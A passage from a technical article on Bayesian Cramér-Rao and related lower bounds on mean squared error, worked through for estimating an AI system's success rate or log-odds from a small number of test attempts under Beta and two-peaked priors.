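| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.0139 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0 | 60 | infinite | 0 | 0.0143 |
| Beta(2.1, 2.1) | 0 | 58 | 141 | 0.0050 | 0.0142 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0.0111 | 0.0134 |

For the uniform prior, the infinite term comes entirely from the data. Neither the uniform nor the Jeffreys density vanishes at the ends, so the inequality does not validly apply in the first two rows, although a lower bound of zero will not mislead anyone. Beta(2, 2) meets this condition but still gives a bound of zero, for the same reason as the triangular density discussed earlier.

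Changing the prior from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2.1, 2.1) changes the MMSE by less than one percent but raises the bound from zero to about a third of the MMSE. No evaluator could say which of the two priors better describes their beliefs. A very low bound can therefore result from a detail in the prior's tails that has almost no effect on the estimate.

Evaluators meet this problem in practice, since Bowyer and colleagues used the uniform prior for small language-model tests. The Jeffreys prior is another common default for binomial data, and *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives two reasons for choosing it. It doesn't depend on the scale used to express the success rate, and its intervals contain the true value about as often as they should, even in samples of moderate size. The Jeffreys prior fails here because its density is proportional to the square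 root of the Fisher information. The density is therefore highest where the Fisher information is largest, which makes the average of that information infinite.

Priors based on earlier tests can have the same problem. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the mean of a weak prior from public evaluation records. It keeps records with at least 20 distinct items, adds half a success and half a failure to each record's counts to compute a smoothed success rate, and averages these rates with equal weight for each benchmark. How much weight to give the prior relative to the new results is a separate choice.

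The choice of prior determines whether the bound is useful. If a Beta prior has mean m and the weight of w attempts, then a = mw and b = (1 − m)w. The bound is positive only if both a and b exceed 2, which requires w to be above 4 when m is 0.5 and above 20 when m is 0.1. An evaluator with ten attempts and a prior mean of 0.1 can therefore get a positive bound only from a prior with more than twice the weight of the data. A weak prior is usually the more honest choice here, but it gives a bound of zero.

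Aras, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors*, note that many natural priors, including uniform ones, have infinite information. They prove another bound that doesn't include the prior information, for priors whose log-density never curves upwards. With ten attempts, this bound would be positive for a Beta(2, 2) prior, where only the prior information is infinite. It can't give a positive value for a uniform prior on a success rate, because the data information is infinite in that case.

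### The same count on the log-odds scale

A change of scale does help. The log-odds of success are η = log(θ/(1 − θ)), which run from minus infinity to infinity and equal 0 when θ is one half. The evaluator still wants to estimate the success rate, but now treats η as the unknown quantity and θ as a function of it. The extended inequality of Gassiat and Stoltz and of Gill and Levit covers this case:

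MSE ≥ (E[dθ/dη])² / (E[I(η)] + I_P)

The derivative dθ/dη is θ(1 − θ). Multiplying the slope of the log-likelihood in θ by this derivative gives its slope in η, which is k − nθ. A Beta(a, b) density for θ becomes a density for η proportional to θ^a(1 − θ)^b, and the slope of its logarithm in η is a − (a + b)θ. This density goes to zero at both ends for every positive a and b, so the uniform and Jeffreys priors now meet the condition that ruled them out on the θ scale.

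Under the uniform prior, the average of θ(1 − θ) is 1/6. The data information is n times this average, or n/6. The prior information is the average of (1 − 2θ)², which is 1/3. The bound on the error of the success rate is then

(1/6)² / (n/6 + 1/3) = 1 / (6(n + 2))

which is exactly the MMSE. The bound of zero has become a perfect one, although the prior, the data and the target are all the same as before.

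This is no accident of the uniform prior. For any Beta prior, the two slopes add up to

(a + k) − (a + b + n)θ = (a + b + n) · (posterior mean − θ)

The score is therefore a constant multiple of the estimation error for every k and θ, which is the condition for equality in the Cauchy-Schwarz step, so the bound equals the MMSE for every Beta prior and any number of attempts. The earlier conclusion that the bound for a success rate is strictly below the MMSE applies only to the form of the inequality in which θ itself is the unknown.

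Tsang notes that it is generally unclear which scale gives the tightest bound. For a count of successes with a Beta prior, no scale gives a tighter bound than the log-odds when the target is the success rate. An evaluator is unlikely to guess this, though, and could not check the guess against an exact figure in a problem where the MMSE is unknown.

### The error of the log-odds themselves

Sometimes the log-odds are the target too. Changes from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 67% both roughly double the odds, so an evaluator interested in proportional changes in a low success rate may prefer this scale. Many models that relate success to task difficulty also use it.

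Under the uniform prior, the data and prior information are the same as before, n/6 and 1/3. The target is now η itself, so the numerator is 1 and

bound = 6/(n + 2)

The MMSE takes more work. If θ has a Beta(α, β) distribution, its log-odds have the same distribution as the difference between the logarithms of two independent gamma variables. Their variances add, giving

Var(η) = ψ₁(α) + ψ₁(β)

where ψ₁ is the trigamma function. For a whole number j, ψ₁(j) is the sum 1/j² + 1/(j + 1)² + 1/(j + 2)² and so on. After k successes under the uniform prior, the posterior variance of the log-odds is therefore ψ₁(k + 1) + ψ₁(n − k + 1).

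The uniform prior makes all n + 1 counts equally likely. By symmetry the two trigamma terms have the same average, so the MMSE is 2/(n + 1) times the sum of ψ₁(1), ψ₁(2) and so on up to ψ₁(n + 1). In that sum the fraction 1/m² occurs m times if m is at most n + 1, and n + 1 times if m is larger. The first group adds up to the harmonic number H(n + 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n + 1), and the second to (n + 1)ψ₁(n + 2). Therefore

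MMSE = (2/(n + 1)) · [H(n + 1) + (n + 1)ψ₁(n + 2)]

For ten attempts, H(11) = 3.020 and 11 · ψ₁(12) = 0.956. The MMSE is 2 × (3.020 + 0.956)/11 = 0.723, and the bound is 0.5.

| Attempts | Bound | MMSE | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.29 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.188 | 0.323 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.123 | 0.48 |

For ten attempts, the square root of the bound corresponds to a typical error of 0.71 in the log-odds, which puts the odds off by a factor of 2.0. The best estimator has a typical error of 0.85, which puts the odds off by a factor of 2.3.

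The ratio of the bound to the MMSE falls as attempts accumulate, because both shrink but the bound shrinks faster. For large n the ratio is close to 3/(log n + 1.58), using the natural logarithm, so it is about 0.35 at a thousand attempts and approaches zero as n grows. The MMSE falls slowly partly because some tests end in all successes or all failures. After n successes in n attempts, the odds are likely to be high, but the data put no upper limit on them. The posterior variance of the log-odds is then ψ₁(n + 1) + π²/6, which stays above 1.64 however large n is.

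Contrary to the common expectation, the Cramér-Rao bound therefore does not become accurate here even with a lot of data. An evaluator who used it to plan a test of 100 attempts would expect a typical error of 0.24 in the log-odds, but the lowest achievable error is 0.35.

The decline is much smaller under a prior with less weight at the extremes. With Beta(3, 3), the ratio for the log-odds is 0.98 before any attempts and 0.97 after ten, and it tends to 0.93. When the success rate is both the unknown quantity and the target, the ratio rises from 0.70 before any attempts to 0.83 after ten, and it also tends to 0.93. The limits agree because the averages of θ(1 − θ) and of its reciprocal swap roles between the two calculations. More attempts therefore tighten the bound for the success rate but loosen it for the log-odds, so the number of attempts alone doesn't show how tight a bound is.

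## Why the bound falls short, and what tighter bounds offer

The formula 1/(E[I(θ)] + I_P) falls below the MMSE for two reasons. In a very short test, prior information makes up most of the denominator, and its reciprocal is usually smaller than the prior variance. In a long test, the data term dominates, and the formula averages the Fisher information before taking the reciprocal, whereas the MMSE is close to the average of the reciprocals. For a Beta(3, 30) prior, the tightness ratio is 0.40 before any attempts, entirely because of the prior term, and approaches 0.73 as the number of attempts grows, entirely because of the averaging.

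### Short tests and the shape of the prior

Before any attempts, the MMSE is the prior variance and the bound is 1/I_P. These are equal only for a normal prior. Zieder, Dytso and Cardone (2022) reach the same conclusion in *An MMSE Lower Bound via Poincaré Inequality* by taking a single observation and letting its noise grow without limit. A very noisy observation carries almost no information, so their limit also describes a test with hardly any runs.

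With several unknowns, their version of the bound is exact in this limit only if the prior is normal and equally wide in every direction. For two independent abilities with normal priors of variance 1 and 100, the total variance is 101, but the formula gives 2²/(1/1 + 1/100), or about 4. An evaluator can avoid this by computing a bound for each ability separately and adding the results.

### A prior with two peaks

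The loss from the prior's shape can be severe even with one unknown. Suppose an evaluator believes that a system either has a skill or lacks it. On some ability scale, the prior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5. The variance is the spread within a group plus the squared distance of each centre from the overall mean:

0.5² + 2² = 4.25

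Near either peak the other component is negligible, so the slope of the log-density is close to −(θ − c)/0.25, where c is the centre of that peak. The average of the squared slope is 0.25/0.25² = 4. The gap between the peaks lowers this average slightly, to 3.99, so the bound is about 0.25.

The square roots of the variance and the bound are 2.06 and 0.50. An evaluator who relied on the bound would think it possible to know the system's ability to within half a point before running it. Moving the peaks out to −20 and 20 would raise the variance to 400.25 but leave the bound at 0.25, because prior information depends on how steep each peak is and hardly at all on how far apart the peaks are.

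Now let the evaluator run the system n times, with normal noise of standard deviation 2 on each run. The average of the runs has noise variance v = 4/n. Write p for the posterior probability that the system has the skill. The posterior variance is

0.25v/(0.25 + v) + p(1 − p) · [4v/(0.25 + v)]²

The first term is the uncertainty about ability within a group, and the second is the uncertainty about which group the system belongs to. Averaging numerically over the possible results gives the MMSE.

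| Runs | Bound | MMSE | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 4.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 1.90 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.99 |

After one run, uncertainty within a group contributes 0.24 to the MMSE, and uncertainty about which group the system is in contributes the other 1.66. The bound is also 0.24, so it is in effect the error of an evaluator who already knows whether the system has the skill, which is usually what the test was meant to find out. The Fisher information in this example is n/4 at every ability, so the gap between the bound and the MMSE comes entirely from the prior's shape. The gap disappears once there are enough runs to identify the system's group.

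### A bound that starts from the prior variance

Klartag and Ordentlich (2024), in *The strong data processing inequality under the heat flow*, prove a bound that is exact when there are no data. For one observation with normal noise of variance v,

MMSE ≥ Var(θ) / (1 + C/v)

C is the Poincaré constant of the prior, the smallest number for which Var(f(θ)) ≤ C · E[f′(θ)²] holds for every smooth function f. If C is finite, the right-hand side approaches the prior variance as the noise grows.

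This bound works for some priors for which the van Trees inequality fails, such as the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, which has C = 1/π². For one reading with noise standard deviation 1, the bound is (1/12)/(1 + 1/π²), or 0.0757. The best estimator that is a straight-line function of the reading has an MSE of 1/13, or 0.0769. The MMSE lies between these two numbers, which are close enough for most practical purposes.

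The bound based on the Poincaré constant doesn't help much when the prior has two peaks. A function that climbs from −1 to 1 between the peaks has a variance near 1 but almost no average squared slope, because the prior puts so little probability there. The Poincaré constant is therefore large, about 400 in the example. The bound is exact before any runs, but after one run it is about 0.04, which is looser than the ordinary bound. It also applies to normal noise, not to counts of successes.

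Zieder and colleagues derive a different bound that becomes exact as the noise grows, for a wide class of priors that includes priors on a few separate values. Computing this bound requires the overall distribution of the data. The paper also gives a formula for the MMSE itself that requires only that distribution and the likelihood, so the bound saves little work. In one example, the unknown is zero with probability 0.6 and otherwise comes from a standard normal distribution. For this example, they obtained both the bound and the MMSE by simulation, with 500,000 iterations.

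### Long tests and the order of averaging

As the number of attempts grows, the posterior variance for a system with true value θ approaches 1/I(θ). The MMSE therefore approaches the average over the prior, E[1/I(θ)], while the bound approaches 1/E[I(θ)]. By Jensen's inequality, E[1/I(θ)] is at least 1/E[I(θ)], and the two are equal only if the Fisher information is the same for every θ. *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints* (2019), which studies how populations of neurons encode a stimulus, describes the limit in these terms. *Integrated Communication and Bayesian Estimation of Fixed Channel States* (2025) also states that the ordinary bound is generally loose no matter how much data there is.

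For Beta(3, 3) the effect is small, 0.214/n against 0.200/n. It can be much larger for a test that measures some systems well and others badly. Suppose that a long test carries 500 units of information about half of the systems an evaluator might face and 5 units about the rest. Then

1/E[I(θ)] = 1/252.5 = 0.0040

E[1/I(θ)] = (1/500 + 1/5)/2 = 0.101

The bound is too low by a factor of 25 because it depends mostly on the systems that the test measures well, while most of the average error comes from systems it measures badly. This can easily happen with capability tests, since tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a system carry little information about its ability.

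The ratio for the log-odds fell towards zero under a uniform prior for the same reason. The Fisher information about the log-odds is nθ(1 − θ), and the average of its reciprocal is infinite because the reciprocal grows so quickly as a system's success rate approaches 0 or 1.

### The expected Cramér-Rao bound

If the true error follows E[1/I(θ)] in large samples, an evaluator might use that quantity directly. Engineers call it the expected Cramér-Rao bound, but it is not a lower bound in a Bayesian problem, as the ability-scale example showed.

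With a Beta(3, 3) prior and ten attempts, the expected bound is 0.214/10 = 0.0214, but the posterior mean has an MSE of 0.0134. Aharon and Tabrikian explain that the expected bound applies only to estimators that are unbiased at every value of θ. For a success rate, it equals the average MSE of the raw rate k/n, and an estimator that uses the prior can have a lower average MSE.

For any Beta(a, b) prior, the expected bound is (n + a + b)/n times the MMSE. With Beta(3, 3), this factor is 1.6 for ten attempts and 1.06 for a hundred; with Beta(3, 30), it is 4.3 for ten attempts. The expected bound is a reasonable forecast of the error when the data far outweigh the prior, and with a Beta prior it overestimates the error. But an evaluator who quotes it as the smallest possible error is wrong, because the MMSE is smaller.

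### Weighting the score

A valid bound can still come close to E[1/I(θ)] in large samples. The van Trees proof multiplies the estimation error by the score, s(x, θ). In 1987 Bobrovsky, Mayer-Wolf and Zakai generalized this proof by letting the multiplier include a weight w(θ) that the analyst chooses.

Start from the joint density p(x, θ) and replace its derivative with the derivative of w·p. The new multiplier is

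u(x, θ) = (1/p) · ∂(w·p)/∂θ = w·s + w′

For a fixed data set, the integral of ∂(w·p)/∂θ is zero if w·p vanishes at both ends of the range. Any estimator therefore drops out, as before. Integrating θ · ∂(w·p)/∂θ by parts leaves −∫ w·p dθ if θ·w·p vanishes at the ends too, so

E[(θ̂(X) − θ) · u] = E[w(θ)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

MSE ≥ (E[w(θ)])² / E[(w·s + w′)²]

A constant weight gives the ordinary bound. Other weights can reduce the influence of regions where the Fisher information is high, and can make w·p vanish at the ends of the range even when the prior density does not.

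For a success rate, try w(θ) = θ(1 − θ). With a Beta(a, b) prior and k successes in n attempts, w·p is proportional to θ^(a + k) · (1 − θ)^(b + n − k), which is zero at both ends for all positive a and b. Taking the derivative and dividing by p,

u = (a + b + n) · (posterior mean − θ)

This is the score from the log-odds calculation, so the weighted bound again equals the MMSE for every number of attempts and every Beta prior, including the uniform prior.

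The match occurs because choosing a weight is equivalent to choosing a scale for the unknown quantity. If η is any smooth increasing function of θ, treating η as the unknown gives the same bound for θ as using the weight w = dθ/dη. For the log-odds, this weight is θ(1 − θ).

Bobrovsky, Mayer-Wolf and Zakai left the choice of weight open in the weighted bound, and Aharon and Tabrikian give this as the reason few people used the bound. Aharon and Tabrikian prove that the bound becomes exact in large samples if the weight is proportional to 1/I(θ). For a success rate, 1/I(θ) is θ(1 − θ)/n, and this weight happens to make the bound exact in small samples as well. An evaluator can therefore choose the weight without knowing the MMSE in advance.

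Another option is to search for the best weight numerically. Mazor and Routtenberg (2025), in *Weighted Bayesian Cramér–Rao Bound for Mixed-Resolution Parameter Estimation*, compared different weights on radio measurements that combine precise readings with one-bit readings, which record only whether a signal is above or below a threshold. One-bit readings resemble passes and failures on a task. Once the signal is strong enough, they always come out the same way and carry no more information, so the error can rise as the signal gets stronger. The ordinary bound did not show this rise. A weight based on the inverse of the Fisher information performed nearly as well as the best weight they could find, and both gave better bounds than the ordinary one.

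The rule does nothing for the two-peaked prior. The Fisher information there is constant, so the recommended weight is constant too, and the bound stays at 0.25 before any runs. An exact weight does exist in that case:

w(θ) = (1/q(θ)) · ∫ (t − m) q(t) dt, with t running from θ to infinity

Here m is the prior mean. With this weight, u equals m − θ and the bound equals the prior variance. In the example, the weight is about 1.5 at the peaks and 3,700 in the middle of the gap. But finding the weight takes the same kind of integrals as computing the variance, so anyone who can find it could compute the variance directly.

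Once the weight is fixed, computing the weighted bound requires only averages over the prior, because the Fisher information is already an average over the data. The bound is therefore easy to compute even where the MMSE is hard to compute. For a single success rate with a Beta prior, though, the MMSE has a one-line formula and is even easier to compute than the bound.

*The augmented van Trees inequality* (2026) also adds a function that the analyst chooses, but its purpose is to bound the largest MSE over all possible true values, so the prior is only a device for the proof. An evaluator whose prior describes real beliefs about a system instead wants the average error under that prior.

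### Averaging over posteriors

The two-stage proof of the van Trees inequality produced a tighter bound as an intermediate step, E[1/J(X)], where J(x) is the average squared slope of the log-posterior for data set x. Bacharach and colleagues prove that this bound always lies between the ordinary bound and the MMSE, whether there is one unknown or several.

With a Beta(3, 3) prior and ten attempts, the posterior after k successes is Beta(3 + k, 13 − k). If J is the information of this density, then 1/J = (k + 1)(11 − k)/2520. Averaging 1/J over k gives a bound of 0.0120, which closes about two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary bound of 0.0111 and the MMSE of 0.0134.

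The gain is larger for the uniform prior. After k successes, 1/J = (k − 1)(9 − k)/880 for every k from 2 to 8. J is infinite after 1 or 9 successes, and the posterior density doesn't vanish at one end after 0 or 10, so these four counts can safely contribute only zero. The other seven sum to 84/880, and dividing by the eleven equally likely counts gives a bound of 0.0087. This is 62% of the MMSE, whereas the ordinary formula gives nothing.

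With no data there is nothing to average over, so for the two-peaked prior this bound also starts at 0.25.

Bacharach and colleagues point out that the analyst needs only integrals of the joint density and its derivatives, not formulas for the posterior or for the overall probability of the data. But the analyst must compute those integrals for every possible data set, and computing the posterior variance takes only the integrals of p, θp and θ²p over the same range. For one unknown quantity, the exact answer is therefore at least as easy to compute. Aharon and Tabrikian make much the same objection to earlier versions of this bound, whose difficulty they compare to that of calculating the posterior mean.

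### Comparing values that are far apart

All the bounds that use a slope share a limitation. A slope depends on the density in the immediate neighbourhood of a point, while a large error may mean mistaking one region of ability for another some distance away. The Weiss-Weinstein bounds deal with this by comparing densities at points a finite distance h apart. With no data, one of the family is

MSE ≥ h² · r(h)² / (2[1 − r(2h)]), where r(h) = ∫ √(q(θ)q(θ + h)) dθ

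This bound holds for every h and becomes the ordinary bound as h shrinks to zero. For the two-peaked prior, the best choice is h = 4.24, slightly more than the distance between the peaks, which gives a bound of 2.12 instead of 0.25. In *A class of Weiss-Weinstein bounds and its relationship with the Bobrovsky-Mayer-Wolf-Zakai bounds*, Chaumette, Renaux and El Korso (2016) describe a broad class of such bounds that needs almost no conditions on the range of the prior and so covers uniform priors. In many cases, letting h shrink to zero yields the weighted bound.

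The Ziv-Zakai bounds start from a guessing problem. For any estimator with error e,

E[e²] = ½ ∫ t · P(|e| ≥ t/2) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

Suppose that the true value is either θ or θ + t and that someone has to guess which. One way is to pick whichever is nearer to the estimate. This guess goes wrong only if the estimate misses the truth by at least t/2. It can't go wrong less often than the best possible guess, so the error probability of the best guess limits the chance of a large estimation error. Combining all pairs of values a distance t apart gives

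P(|e| ≥ t/2) ≥ A(t), where A(t) = Σ ∫ min[p(x, θ), p(x, θ + t)] dθ

The sum runs over data sets. Substituting A(t) into the first formula produces the bound.

*A Comprehensive Study on Ziv-Zakai Lower Bounds on the MMSE* (Jeong, Dytso and Cardone, 2024) examines this version and two others. The first, called valley-filling, replaces A(t) with the largest value that A takes at t or beyond, which is valid because P(|e| ≥ t/2) never rises as t grows. The second, the single-point version, replaces the integral over t with the largest value of t²A(t)/2.

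With no data, the sum disappears and A(t) is the overlap between the prior and a copy of itself moved by t. For the two-peaked prior, moving the copy by 4 puts one of its peaks exactly on top of the other peak of the original. The overlap is then one half, and the single-point bound is 4² × 0.5/2 = 4.0. The other figures come from the same overlap function:

| Bound before any runs | Value for the two-peaked prior |
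|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian Cramér-Rao | 0.25 |
| Ziv-Zakai | 1.85 |
| Weiss-Weinstein | 2.12 |
| Ziv-Zakai with valley-filling | 2.94 |
| Ziv-Zakai, single-point | 4.00 |
| Prior variance (exact) | 4.25 |

Jeong and colleagues made similar comparisons with no data, using mixtures of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and varying the distance between the peaks and the weight on each. The Ziv-Zakai bound was tighter than the Cramér-Rao bound and an entropy-based bound in every setting they tried except pure normal priors, where all three were exact. The single-point version was not exact for a normal prior, but it was the tightest of all when the prior was sharply concentrated around separate peaks, so their rule of thumb is to prefer it for "peaky" priors.

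They also prove that for a continuous unknown quantity, the version without valley-filling is exact if and only if every posterior is symmetric with a single peak. This requirement is much weaker than the ordinary bound's, since the posteriors need not be normal or equally wide. A uniform prior with no data meets it, and the bound then equals the prior variance, 1/12.

Success rates fail the test because most of their posteriors are lopsided. After one attempt under a uniform prior, the smaller of the two probabilities is 1 − θ − t for a failure and θ for a success. These add up to 1 − t. Integrating over θ from 0 to 1 − t gives A(t) = (1 − t)², so the bound is

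½ ∫ t(1 − t)² dt = 1/24

The MMSE is 1/18, so the bound is 75% of the MMSE. For ten attempts, the posteriors are more symmetric on average, and numerical integration gives a bound of about 0.0127, compared with an MMSE of 0.0139.

That result is respectable, but it takes more computation than the MMSE itself. It requires the chance of a wrong guess for every pair of success rates, and each of those chances is a sum over eleven counts. The MMSE requires only one posterior variance for each count. The bound is more useful when the chance of a wrong guess has a simple formula, as it often does for signals in normal noise.

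### Learning the bound from data

All these bounds assume that the analyst can write down the prior and the likelihood. When that isn't possible, a neural network can learn from examples the score (the slope of the log-posterior), and the score's average square can be used to estimate the ordinary bound. One approach learns the score directly from pairs of true values and measurements. The other learns the prior and the measurement process separately, so the analyst can build in what is known about how the measurements arise.

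Pairs of true values and test results are hard to obtain for capability estimates because nobody knows the true success rates of past AI systems. The true values would have to come from a simulator. An evaluator with a simulator can also train a network to predict θ from the test results and measure its squared error on fresh simulations. That error approximates the MMSE from above, and obtaining it takes no more effort than learning the score.

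A learned bound also has the looseness of the formula it estimates. With a two-peaked prior, a perfectly trained network would still give 0.25. An imperfect one might overestimate the bound, and the result would then no longer be a guaranteed lower bound on the error.

### When the exact error is as easy to compute

Weinstein and Weinstein (2014), in *Inequalities for the Bayes Risk*, call the posterior variance and its average "the ultimate lower bounds", since the posterior mean attains them. Every other bound is at best equal to these and earns its place only by being easier to compute or to analyse. For the commonest problem in few-sample testing, none of them is easier:

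| Quantity, for ten attempts and a uniform prior | Value | What the evaluator must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound on the θ scale | 0 | two averages over the prior |
| Posterior-averaged bound | 0.0087 | the information of each possible posterior |
| Ziv-Zakai bound | 0.0127 | the best guess for every pair of success rates |
| Weighted bound, w = θ(1 − θ) | 0.0139 | two averages over the prior, once the weight is chosen |
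| MMSE | 0.0139 | the variance of each possible posterior |
| Expected Cramér-Rao bound (not a floor) | 0.0167 | one average over the prior |

Computing the MMSE doesn't require a Beta prior either. With any prior for a single success rate, an evaluator can use a grid of 1,000 values of θ to compute the posterior variance for each of the eleven counts. This takes 11,000 likelihood evaluations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

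Computing the MSE directly is harder when there are many unknowns, such as a separate ability for each of twenty kinds of task. A grid with 1,000 points per ability is then infeasible. Mazor and Routtenberg describe an alternative in which the analyst draws many values from the prior and weights each by the likelihood of the observed data to approximate the posterior mean. To get the MSE, the analyst repeats this for many simulated data sets. Using 10,000 draws for each of 10,000 data sets requires 100 million likelihood evaluations, and sharply concentrated likelihoods need more draws because most draws receive almost no weight. Mazor and Routtenberg consider direct computation impractical in high dimensions even with this method.

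An evaluator can combine a lower bound with a simulation to estimate the MMSE. The evaluator picks a practical estimator, draws true values from the prior, simulates test results and records the average squared error. Apart from simulation noise, the MMSE lies between a valid bound and that average. If the two are close, as 0.0757 and 0.0769 were for the single noisy reading, the evaluator knows the MMSE well enough without computing it. If they are far apart, either the estimator is poor or the bound is loose, and the evaluator can try a tighter bound to find out which.

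## Why the bound is not a floor under the posterior error of one evaluation

A lower bound on the MMSE, however tight, applies to an average over all the true values in the prior and all the results the test might produce. An evaluation report describes only one result. *Flexible resources for quantum metrology* (2016) states that the van Trees inequality bounds the average variance of the posterior. The variance for one result can be smaller than the bound if the variances for other results are large enough to keep the average at or above it.

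### Posterior variance for each count

With a Beta(3, 3) prior and ten attempts, the bound is 1/90, or 0.0111. After k successes the posterior is Beta(3 + k, 13 − k), and its variance is (3 + k)(13 − k)/4352. Averaged over the prior, the probability of k successes is (k + 1)(k + 2)(11 − k)(12 − k)/12012.

| Successes | Chance of either count | Posterior variance | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
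| 0 or 10 | 4% | 0.0090 | 0.095 |
| 1 or 9 | 11% | 0.0110 | 0.105 |
| 2 or 8 | 18% | 0.0126 | 0.112 |
| 3 or 7 | 24% | 0.0138 | 0.117 |
| 4 or 6 | 28% | 0.0145 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.0147 | 0.121 |

Four of the eleven counts (0, 1, 9 and 10) give a posterior variance below the bound, and the evaluator has a 15% chance of seeing one of them. The variance is only slightly below the bound for 1 or 9 successes (0.01103 against 0.01111), but about a fifth below it for 0 or 10. The bound still holds because it applies to the average of the variances, weighted by the probability of each count, and that average is the MMSE of 0.0134.

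A tighter bound makes it more common for the posterior variance to fall below the bound. The log-odds version of the bound equals the MMSE, and six of the eleven possible counts, with a combined probability of one third, give a posterior variance below it. With a Beta(3, 30) prior, the ordinary bound is 0.0008 and the smallest possible posterior variance is 0.0015, so all eleven variances exceed the bound, but only because it is so loose. In the Gaussian case, the bound is a floor under every posterior variance because all results give the same variance.

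The realised error is the distance between the reported estimate and the system's true success rate, and no bound of this kind limits it from below. For example, three successes give a posterior mean of 0.375. If the true rate is also 0.375, the error is zero, although the evaluator cannot know that.

### Averages at one true success rate

The bound doesn't apply to repeated tests of the same system, because it limits error averaged over the prior and the system has one fixed success rate. With the Beta(3, 3) prior and ten attempts, the MSE of the posterior mean at a true rate θ is [9 − 26θ(1 − θ)]/256. The posterior variance that the evaluator would report, averaged over the possible success counts at that rate, is [39 + 90θ(1 − θ)]/4352.

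| True success rate | MSE of the posterior mean | Average posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0303 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.0189 | 0.0123 |
| 0.3 | 0.0138 | 0.0133 |
| 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0141 |

Both columns average to 0.0134 over the prior, but as the true rate moves away from one half, the reported variance falls and the actual MSE rises. For true rates between about 0.385 and 0.615, even the actual MSE is below the bound of 0.0111. At a true rate of 0.05, the reported variance is on average only a third of the MSE, because the prior pulls the estimate towards one half. The prior gives less than a 1% chance to rates below 0.1, so the large errors there barely affect the average.

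A similar discrepancy appears in physics. *Frequentist and Bayesian Quantum Phase Estimation* (Li, Pezzè and colleagues, 2018) covers measurements with two possible outcomes, like a pass or a failure, whose probabilities depend on an unknown phase. Li and colleagues fixed the true phase and averaged the posterior variance over the possible results. With few measurements, this average could be well below the classical Cramér-Rao bound, even with a flat prior. They see no contradiction, because the posterior variance describes how plausible different values are after one set of results, while the classical bound concerns the scatter of estimates over repeated experiments. They also point out that bounds for a randomly varying quantity imply nothing about the estimation of a fixed one.

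### Ten failures in ten attempts

The smallest posterior variances come with the most lopsided posteriors. After ten failures and no successes, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 11), whose density, 11(1 − θ)¹⁰, decreases from θ = 0 to θ = 1. The posterior mean is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the standard deviation is about 0.077.

The probability that the success rate exceeds u is (1 − u)¹¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

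u = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.238

*Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* derives the same formula and lists a limit of 0.24 for ten trials, almost three times the mean. A reader who sees only "0.083, standard deviation 0.077" and assumes a normal curve would put the limit at 0.21 and would also give some probability to negative success rates. The normal curve is worse further out, where it gives a 0.13% chance of a rate more than three standard deviations above the mean (above 0.31 here), while the actual posterior gives 1.6%.

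Methods without a prior give somewhat higher limits. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 0.26. The usual shortcut, the "Rule of Three", approximates it as 3/n, which is 0.30 for ten attempts. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. All three limits allow a success rate of one in five, and a system with that rate fails ten times in a row with probability 0.11.

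More attempts reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with probability 0.005, which has a 0.7% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials. The paper therefore treats an unbroken run of failures as evidence that the rate is below a chosen tolerance, not as proof that it is zero. For a tolerance of 10%, its rule requires 29 failures in a row.

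A success can also widen the posterior in a particular evaluation, even though the average posterior variance falls with every attempt. If the eleventh attempt succeeds, the posterior variance rises from 0.0059 to 0.0093. The expected variance after that attempt is only 0.0054, because another failure is much more likely.

Whether ten failures count as a precise result also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the posterior standard deviation is 1.32 after no successes and 0.60 after five, so the count with the smallest error in the success rate has the largest error in the log-odds. Under a uniform prior, the bound for the log-odds is 0.5, and the posterior variance is below it only for 3 to 7 successes. At the extreme counts, the variance was below the bound for the success rate but is well above the bound for the log-odds.

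### Lower bounds for the data actually observed

Ghosh (1993), in *Cramer-Rao bounds for posterior variances*, developed bounds on the posterior variance after a particular result. The simplest is Var(θ | x) ≥ 1/J(x), where J(x) is the average squared slope of the log-posterior. This bound also appears in the two-stage proof of the van Trees inequality.

For the Beta(3, 3) prior and ten attempts, the bound after k successes is (k + 1)(11 − k)/2520. After three successes, it is 0.0127, close to the posterior variance of 0.0138. After no successes, it is 0.0044, about half the posterior variance of 0.0090. The bound is therefore weakest when the posterior is lopsided.

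With a uniform prior and ten failures, the formula is simply wrong. J is 1100/9, so 1/J is 0.0082, which is larger than the true variance of 0.0059. The posterior density is 11 at θ = 0, and the proof needs it to vanish there. Li and colleagues give a version with a correction for the ends of the range:

Var(θ | x) ≥ (1 − f)²/J(x)

For a success rate with posterior mean m, f is m times the posterior density at 0 plus (1 − m) times the density at 1. Here f = 11/12, and the corrected bound is 0.00006, which is valid but about a hundred times smaller than the variance. Most of the loss comes from the slope of the log-posterior, which no longer averages to zero. Subtracting its average of −11 before squaring reduces J from 122.2 to 1.22 and raises the bound to 0.0057, or 97% of the variance. An evaluator has little reason to do this, because the exact variance, 11/(144 × 13), takes one line to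 calculate.

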